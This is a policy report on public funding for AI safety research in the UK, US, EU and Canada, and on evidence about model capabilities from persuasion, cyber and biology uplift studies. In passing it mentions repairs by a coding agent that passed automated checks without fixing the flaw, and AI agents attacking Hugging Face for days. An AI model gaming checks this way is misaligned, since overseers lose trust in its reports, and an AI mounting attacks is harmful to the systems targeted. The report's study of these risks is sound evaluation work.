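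Those first judgements were also quick. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and results were due on 17 September, according to the timetable in the government's grant listing for the Alignment Project. Any popular open call has to sort many proposals cheaply, and one British funder recently got this wrong. In a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, an AI system rejected half the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, agreed to reassess all the rejected applications (*Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

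The later steps took longer than planned. UK AISI had intended to notify applicants by 19 November, and some teams may have heard before the awards were made public. The government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* in February 2026, more than five months after the deadline for outlines.

Short timetables also made hiring difficult. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Applicants pointed out that starting within two weeks of signing left no time to hire anyone. UK AISI replied that they could build recruitment into the timetable and that it would not reject a strong proposal for needing time to recruit. But the rules still favour groups with staff already in place. A doctoral student can lead a project only if employed by the host institution,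 and the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

Partners in a pooled fund may pay for projects separately rather than from one account. DSIT's template applies only to the projects that DSIT funds. The other partners may use different terms, so a researcher's freedom to publish can depend on which partner funds the project. CIFAR's programme funded four of the Canadian projects. Two of them, at the Edmonton institute Amii, get C$165,000 each for a year, with an option to extend for another (Amii, 2026). Companies that apply may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business.

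The arrangement appeals to funders because they can add money without building a grant programme of their own. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's $7.5 million would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted and would not influence the selection. Even with safeguards, money from AI companies creates a potential conflict of interest, because the field studies those companies' models.

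The United States opened a smaller pool earlier, in 2023, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched the $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. NSF shared the cost with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. University researchers applied through NSF's ordinary grant system, and no AI company was a partner. The programme funded research on building systems that remain safe in unexpected conditions, so like the Alignment Project it was better suited to finding mitigations than to establishing what a particular model could do.

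In February 2026 the government said that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer, but it has not. By August, UK AISI had written on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. A laboratory deciding whether to hire someone for this work may care more about the cancelled round than about the size of the last one.

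### Contracts and tenders

With a contract, the government decides what it needs to know and pays someone to find out. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, took this approach in 2025, offering €9.08 million in six lots. Five lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* said the work was meant to help the office monitor compliance. The CBRN and loss-of-control lots were worth €1.8 million each and the cyber lot €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

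The work starts with workshops at which contractors and officials work out how an AI model could cause harm. These produce scenarios and thresholds, and the contractors then build tests to match. The tender notice, reposted by the German procurement site AuftragSelect, describes the new evaluation tools as "private to the Commission". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to do well on the test questions, but it also prevents other scientists from checking whether the tests measure what the regulator thinks they measure. Tests funded by an open grant would usually be easier for other scientists to check, but also easier for developers to train on.

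A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot and must supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). One partner, SecureBio, will develop the biological tests. It had already won a contract for similar work from the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (SecureBio, 2026). An organisation that sells evaluations to both the EU and the US can reuse what it learns, but it may also repeat its mistakes.

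Bids were due on 25 August 2025, about five and a half weeks after BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported the launch, which left little time to assemble a consortium and learn the procurement rules. SecureBio announced the result on 3 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. The LessWrong post argued that AI safety groups were missing such contracts because they lacked experience in applying. Its author runs a procurement company and so has an interest in saying this, but offered to help for free, and the winning bid did come from a consortium of several established organisations.

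Small contracts can fund work on narrower questions. DSIT paid about £64,000 for an outside review of how UK AISI assesses risk, recorded in a notice titled *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. Few academics would have proposed that project unprompted, and it is useful because the client had to decide something about its methods.

Britain is now buying research from companies too. In August 2026 it opened the first four competitions in a scheme to buy and test British AI technology for public services, which has £100 million over its lifetime (HM Treasury, 2026). One of the four concerns security testing for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (Salvador, 2026). Such a scheme may yield a testing product that government departments can use. It is less suited to finding out whether agents are safe enough to deploy, because the supplier wants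 to sell the next version.

### Directed programmes, prizes and intermediaries

In a directed programme, the funder picks a technical goal and assembles teams to reach it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI, for example, combines specialists in mathematics, formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) and the social side of AI, as its list of *Funded projects* shows. A director can connect work that grant-holders would otherwise have pursued separately. But many teams then depend on one person's judgement of what will work.

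A prize lets entrants choose their own methods. The US defence research agency DARPA used one in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built systems to find and repair software flaws. Judges could plant flaws and count how many each system fixed. A scoring rule is much harder to write for research on whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, because a reassuring answer might be correct or might come from a careless test. Prizes also leave entrants with much of the financial risk, which tends to exclude the small groups that also struggle with payment in arrears.

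Canada's government funds outside researchers through an intermediary, CIFAR. It pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, listed in the federal *Grants and Contributions* records, and CIFAR runs the competitions. CIFAR works with three national AI institutes, Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, on what its president called an ["applied and investigator-led research stream"]. The programme has C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

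CIFAR's first ten AI Safety Catalyst Grants, in June 2025, were worth C$100,000 each for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

CIFAR reserved its second call for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, with up to C$70,000 a year for two years. It published the call in October 2025 (CIFAR, 2025), and *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) named the eight winners the following March. CIFAR has also given C$700,000 to each of two larger "Solution Networks", one working on dialect bias in AI and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated content (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*).

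An intermediary keeps ministers from choosing individual projects, which is valuable if a finding might embarrass them. But the Canadian programme has spent much of its effort on subjects not closely related to weapons and cyberattacks. Its directors said at the start that they would focus on known current and emerging risks rather than longer-term threats to human survival. Its grants are also small. C$100,000 can pay for a researcher to study an open-weight model for a year, but it would cover little of the cost of a laboratory uplift study. A government that wants research on dual-use models has to specify this in its agreement with the intermediary.

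### Computing resources

Some support comes as computing time, model credits or staff help instead of cash. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing to its grant-holders, and UK AISI told applicants that they could request dedicated hardware where security or safety required it. Computing time can be worth more than a modest grant to a team testing whether a large open-weight model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, but it does not by itself provide access to the weights of closed models.

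The National AI Research Resource is the main US attempt to provide researchers with shared computing, data and tools on a national scale. It was still a pilot, begun in 2024, when NTIA recommended that computing programmes give priority to research on dual-use models and ways to reduce their risks. Researchers and students apply with their own questions, so the resource's effect on this research depends on how the people allocating machine time rank a safety evaluation against, say, a climate science project.

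On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would make the resource permanent by putting it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, argued that without shared resources, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The committee's vote does not make the bill law or provide money for it. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan were also drafting a wider AI bill that would combine the resource with rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Including the resource in that bill could get it through Congress, or could delay it, because state powers are much more contested than the resource, which no committee member opposed.

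## How much do governments spend, and how stable is it?

The US government gives CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both figures are whole agency budgets that also cover staff and in-house tests, so they are much larger than whatever either agency spends on outside research.

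The table lists these budgets separately from programmes that exist to fund outside research. The sums cover different periods, and only the two agency budgets are annual.

| Government | Sum | What it pays for | Part for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million a year | CAISSI | Not separated in this figure |
| United States | $20 million, launched in 2023 | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants | All, including money from two philanthropic funders |
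| United Kingdom | £66 million in 2025/26 | UK AISI | Not separated in this figure |
| United Kingdom | £5 million, launched in 2025 | Challenge Fund | All |
| United Kingdom and partners | £27 million, first round | Alignment Project | All, including money from companies and donors |
| Canada | C$27 million | Research programme run by CIFAR | All goes through CIFAR, which is outside government |
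| European Union | €9.08 million, offered in 2025 | AI Office tender on model risks | All, as contracts |

The £66 million is DSIT's allocation to UK AISI for a single year. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project total £32 million, but partners supplied part of that and the projects run across more than one financial year, so grants are probably well under half of UK AISI's spending. Much of the rest presumably pays for its own researchers. According to DSIT (2026), UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by spring 2026 and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

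The EU's tender is about the size of the annual budget of CAISSI in the United States, but all of it goes to contractors, so the tender may well have given outside researchers more money than CAISSI does in a year.

### What Congress has provided

CAISSI is funded through its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The centre's $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have given it less, but it seems not to have done so, since NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts the centre's starting level at $11.0 million.

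The administration asked for $28.0 million for 2027. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up AI innovation, widen adoption of American AI abroad and secure dominance over foreign competitors, so much of the money might not go towards studying risks. ARI, which supports the centre, made a similar case in its *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged House appropriators to fund NIST's AI testing and security work because it was critical to keeping America's edge.

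The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That cut is almost seven times the centre's increase, although NIST planned to protect its work on AI, biotechnology and cybersecurity.

Congress often rejects proposed cuts. For 2026, the administration sought to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, but a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. In the final agreement, NIST's main research account received $392 million more than in 2025, an increase of nearly half. But $405.3 million of that account was for outside projects selected by members of Congress, and funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

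The President's 2027 request would cut funding for the federal science agencies in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill by 31.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. On 13 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with smaller cuts, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The vote was 32 to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. NSF's budget would fall 20% to $7 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). NIST's laboratories would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the President had requested. The fiscal year began on 1 October, and in November ABC News still reported the centre's allocation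 as $10 million.

### Why the $20 million bill is not a budget

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation creates or continues the programme and often specifies how much Congress may provide. An appropriation then lets the agency spend money. Congress can appropriate less than the authorised amount, or nothing.

On 25 June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million over six years. There are no reports of a vote by the full House since then. Even if the bill became law, it would only authorise the money, and the centre would have to compete for it in every annual spending bill.

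Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that a better estimate would be ready by the time the bill reached the floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. The $20 million is therefore a placeholder, and it is lower than the $28 million the administration requested for 2027.

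A less prominent clause in the bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire, which could matter as much to outside researchers. If the centre's budget grew but its staff could not, it would have a strong reason to buy more work from universities and non-profits. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it.

Establishing the centre in law would still give it some protection, because abolishing an office created by Congress generally takes another law, while an administration can reorganise one that exists only by executive decision. But on a budget of $10 million, even a legally permanent centre could not fund much external research.

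### The Genesis Mission's $5 billion

In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion for AI in science, which is 500 times CAISSI's annual budget. The money is for the Genesis Mission, a programme to promote American dominance in AI that the White House had announced without a budget in November 2025. It will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

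This money funds the use of AI, not research into its dangers. A biologist with a Genesis award might train a model to design proteins, but the programme's stated purpose doesn't include testing whether the same model could help someone design a toxin. Some awards may produce useful evidence about risk as a by-product. To get more, the government could require projects that build powerful biological models to spend a share of each award on safety testing. One per cent of $5 billion would be $50 million, five times what CAISSI receives in a year.

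Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it does not add to the research budget. Overall federal research funding was also due to fall in 2027. An NSF programme on AI safety could therefore have to compete with this large new commitment for a share of a smaller total.

### The UK package of October 2026

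Britain sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, so UK AISI gets more warning of funding changes than CAISSI does. The 2025 Spending Review gave UK AISI £240 million, part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Wired-Gov lists what appears to be the same £2 billion as covering 2026 to 2030. If UK AISI's share is spread evenly over those four years, it gets £60 million a year, or $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which fits ABC News' comparison with CAISSI. The £60 million is slightly less than the £66 million UK AISI had in 2025/26, so the settlement offered stable funding without growth.

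On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, increasing the Spending Review's allocation by half. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. The £120 million is a total, not an annual rate, so its effect on the yearly budget depends on how quickly it is spent. It would raise a £60 million annual budget to £100 million if spread over three years, or to £180 million for a single year if spent all at once. Ministers could revise their plans at a further spending review, which is due in 2027 according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026).

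The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the £120 million in his Budget on 28 October, as part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also reported a new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

Most of the other security money in the package is for defences:

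- £165 million for biosecurity, made up of £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for AI-based cyber defences, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators
- £24 million for the cybersecurity of hospitals, schools, local authorities and other public services

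The £25 million fund, five times the size of UK AISI's original Challenge Fund, will pay people outside government to develop defensive products. These products could reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but recipients need not investigate what any particular model can do or whether its safeguards work.

None of the £120 million is set aside for outside researchers. If UK AISI gave them a tenth of it, the £12 million would pay for about 27 projects of the Alignment Project's average size.

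Britain also spends far more on AI research in general than on the study of AI's risks. According to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026. That is nearly seven times UK AISI's settlement in the Spending Review. Some of UKRI's money reaches safety research, because UKRI helps fund the Alignment Project. A small change in UKRI's priorities could therefore help this field as much as a large increase in UK AISI's budget.

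### Comparison with private money

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution equals 16 years of CAISSI's current budget, and its $36 million grant to Redwood Research equals more than three and a half. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to the field, which was 35 times CAISSI's annual allocation and more than four times UK AISI's.

These ratios exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a donor may pay out a commitment over several years and part of the money goes to training and recruiting people. They also compare one donor's entire portfolio in the field with single agencies, leaving out NSF and UKRI. Even so, the US government is a minor funder of this research, while the UK government is a substantial one.

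Companies contribute on a similar scale to governments when they choose to. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project equalled three-quarters of CAISSI's annual budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, twice the government's £100 million. But credits are worth less than cash to a laboratory that needs to pay staff, and providing them probably costs the companies much less than the stated value.

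Private funding is growing faster than public funding but is not necessarily steadier. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared the projected $40 billion a year from AI wealth to four or five Gates Foundations, but he presented the $40 billion as a modelled figure, not a commitment. Government grants are not secure either, because a change of minister or a late spending bill can stop them.

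### When programmes are cut or end after one round

Even after Congress appropriates money, researchers may not receive it. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants the agency was holding up, and about "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending in 2026. According to Kovac, he replied that he did not know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. The $1 billion covers all of NSF's fields, and there is no breakdown of how much was for AI safety. When a grant is held up, a university that hired a researcher expecting the money must either pay the salary itself or let the researcher go.

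In Britain the more common problem has been that programmes stop after one round, as the Systemic Safety Grants and the Alignment Project both did. A six-month Alignment Project grant that started when the government announced the awards would have ended around August 2026. With no second round to apply to, the team would have had to find another funder or break up. The two Canadian projects at Amii are better placed because their grants include an option to extend.

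The damage from a funding interruption depends on the type of research. A mathematical proof or a published method for filtering training data remains useful after the team disperses, but test questions become less useful as models improve unless someone keeps writing harder ones. Uplift studies are especially vulnerable because their precision depends on the number of participants. If a study planned for 200 people stops after 100, its margin of error is about 40% wider. That may be enough to hide a real effect, in which case the funder would have paid half the cost of the study and might learn nothing from it.

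A government with a fixed budget could reduce this waste by reserving money for renewals. For example, the Alignment Project's £27 million could have paid for 40 initial projects of average size and second grants for the best 20, instead of 60 projects with no promise of renewal. The funder would support fewer new teams and have to reject some good applications in the first round. This approach would suit laboratory studies and tests that need regular updates, but not exploratory work, where the funder gains by trying many ideas.

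## What has publicly funded research shown about model capabilities?

Publicly funded studies have shown that AI systems can find and repair software flaws that conventional tools miss, and that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions. They have found only weak evidence that 2025 models enabled beginners to carry out a complete cyberattack. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the technology can change before a careful study is finished.

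### Four methods and their usual errors

Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but a high score often overstates how useful a model is in practice, because whoever wrote the question has already identified the problem and described it in expert terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a test on troubleshooting virology experiments in which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on such questions, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely than beginners without access to complete the main sequence of tasks in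 a real laboratory.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something harmful, such as plan an attack. The result depends on their skill, time and ideas, so the model may still be dangerous even if they find nothing. A success can also mislead unless someone checks what the same people could do without the model. Chan and colleagues describe an MIT classroom exercise in which chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to obtain them. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, later compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

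An uplift study randomly assigns people to work with or without a model, then compares their results. When these studies are wrong, they usually miss a real effect, because samples are small and few participants finish the hardest tasks.

Researchers can forecast capabilities by testing successive models on the same kind of task and extending the trend. These forecasts usually go wrong by assuming that the past rate of progress will continue. UK AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If models can handle a one-hour task today, in a year they would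 handle tasks of 2.8 hours at the first rate (2 to the power 12/8) and 5.9 hours at the second (2 to the power 12/4.7).

Expert forecasts can also be too high. In the laboratory trial, 5% of the beginners with AI completed the main sequence, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%.

Four studies provide much of the evidence from people and from working software. One of them had only private funding and is included for comparison.

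| Study | Who paid | Who ran it | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | UK AISI, at least in part | UK AISI staff with university researchers | Weights of open models; ordinary use of closed ones |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Two US government agencies; AI companies gave model credits | The agencies ran the contest; outside teams built the systems | Mostly closed models, through programming interfaces |
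| Cyberattack uplift trial | UK AISI | RAND | Closed models that still refused some requests |
| Laboratory uplift trial | Private funders | Active Site, a research organisation | Closed models with their safety classifiers switched off |

### Why weak elicitation understates a capability

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers can do this by writing better instructions, giving the model tools, allowing it more attempts or training it further for the task. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, a model cannot score above its true ability, but it can easily score below it. A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and careless testing makes that estimate lower.

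The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task one time in ten. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure. But an attacker who can see whether an attack worked needs only one success, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 41% in five attempts and 88% in twenty.

The persuasion experiments measured the effect of elicitation directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. UK AISI staff worked on the study with academics from Oxford, the London School of Economics,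 Cornell, Stanford and MIT, so the research was partly in-house.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- Two versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The later version had received different training after its initial training on text. By contrast, the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only 1.6 points.
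- Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.
- For the open models, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one it ranked highest, which added 2.3 points. With this method, a small model with 8 billion parameters became as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o.
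- Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

The researchers estimated that combining the most effective choices would produce an average shift of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested. An evaluator who tried only an average setup would have missed about 40% of the effect.

The gains in persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have caused the gains, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The instruction seems to have worked by making the model produce more claims.

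In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. But the participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, and outside an experiment most people can end the conversation. Political persuasion is also a different risk from weapons or hacking. The result for the small model is relevant to both kinds of risk, because anyone with a model's weights can do the same kind of extra training.

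Poor elicitation by users also affects uplift studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a computer-based trial by researchers at Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. We include it only for comparison. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so the participants got less from them than they could have.

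How hard researchers should work to get the most from a model therefore depends on whose use of it they are studying. If they want to know what an untrained person might do with a chatbot, they should let participants use it in their own way, mistakes included. Researchers studying what a foreign intelligence service might do should use the best tools and specialists they can get, and will probably still achieve less than the service could.

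### Finding and repairing software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge tested what outside teams could do with the models given two years and substantial funding. DARPA ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency that funds medical technology. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final and received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). The top three shared another $8.5 million. The finalists came from universities and companies, and each built a system that had to work without human help for about 143 hours.

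Organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, such as the network tool Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the AI models could not have seen the answers in training. A system earned points for producing an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a repair that left the program working. Later submissions earned fewer points, and a system that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its score.

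DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

The contest had no comparison group, so these figures alone do not show how much the AI contributed. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later provided a comparison by running an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. The contestants' systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, and neither approach found the remaining seven. Some of the researchers had a stake in the contest's headline result because they work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, but their comparison makes that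 result look less impressive.

The AI's clearest contribution was therefore 22 flaws, about a third of those planted, rather than 86%. These were often the more difficult ones. Some could be triggered only by a correctly structured PDF file, for example, or by an input that satisfied a mathematical condition, which random changes almost never produce. The comparison also favored the fuzzer, because the researchers pointed it at the parts of each program that contained flaws, while the contestants had to search everything.

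Repairs were less reliable than the scores suggested. The researchers asked a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic to repair the flaws, giving it the inputs that triggered them. Its repairs passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected the repairs for 20 of these. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two best teams got about 80% of their repairs right, while two other teams got less than a third right.

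The ranking also reflected engineering as much as AI capability. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept running. The systems in second and third place had both stopped working long before the end. A system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three, according to Zhang and colleagues. A contest score is a poor estimate of what the underlying models could do, and it probably understates their capability.

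The systems have proved useful outside the contest. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who found flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They earned $830,000 of the money. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools, and Theori, which placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. The ability to find flaws would also help an attacker, but the contest did not measure the later stages of an attack, such as moving through a network after breaking in.

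### How much do models help beginners?

UK AISI commissioned RAND to study those later stages. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people and gave half of them AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control groups had no AI. Participants attempted three sequences of tasks, each making up a complete attack.

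Most differences in attack completion rates between people with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that result was not significant either. Nearly everyone failed the harder sequences with or without AI, so those sequences provided little evidence about uplift.

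An improvement of 18 points would matter a great deal, but the sample was too small to be sure it was real. If half the participants were novices, split evenly between the two conditions, each group had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference could be as wide as 22 points. A study would need roughly 120 novices in each group to reduce that margin to about 13 points.

The novices' gains came mostly at the start. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than speeding up every step. Refusals also slowed participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of the people refused had to follow up three or more times. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards would not face that delay, so the trial probably understates the uplift from an equally capable model whose weights are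 public. The trial also measured people working with models, not agents working alone. Few novices in the trial could complete a difficult attack with a chatbot's help, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days in 2026.

The most informative trial in laboratory biology, by Hong and colleagues, was privately funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet and leading AI models, and half had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

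Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing human cells, 69% to 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

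That range includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish the main sequence. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is reasonable evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but not evidence that they had none.

Participants' behaviour suggests why strong benchmark scores did not carry over to practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners could not recognise the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

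Government researchers have done some of this work themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert DNA into bacteria. The pilot included a control group with only internet access, but its ten participants were too few to test much beyond the procedure.

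UK AISI's in-house work produced more alarming results. Access to a model made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. UK AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but interpreting this finding requires knowing how many novices would have succeeded without the model.

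These results conflict less than they seem to, because writing a plan is a text task, while carrying it out takes manual work. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift so far is mainly in digital work, though they warn against comparing figures from studies with such different tasks. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which people overstate the barrier of practical skill and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus.

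The existing trials may also have studied the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers, so they may gain more from a model than a complete beginner would. A publicly funded trial with biology students would fill an important gap if the funder paid for a sample large enough to detect a moderate effect.

### How long is the policymaking runway?

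The policymaking runway is the delay between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in open-weight models. During this delay, a government can test the closed model, warn network defenders and consider how to treat the next open release.

Researchers measure the runway by testing open and closed models on the same tasks, finding the closed model whose score an open model matches, and calculating the time between the two models' release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method in 2026. It is in-house government research, not an external study.

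UK AISI first used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suitable for a technically minded beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. UK AISI also placed models in simulated company networks and counted how many steps of an attack they completed. One 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

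The resulting estimate is four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The midpoint has fallen from eight months to five and a half. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated four to eight months, using other organisations' data and not looking only at hacking.

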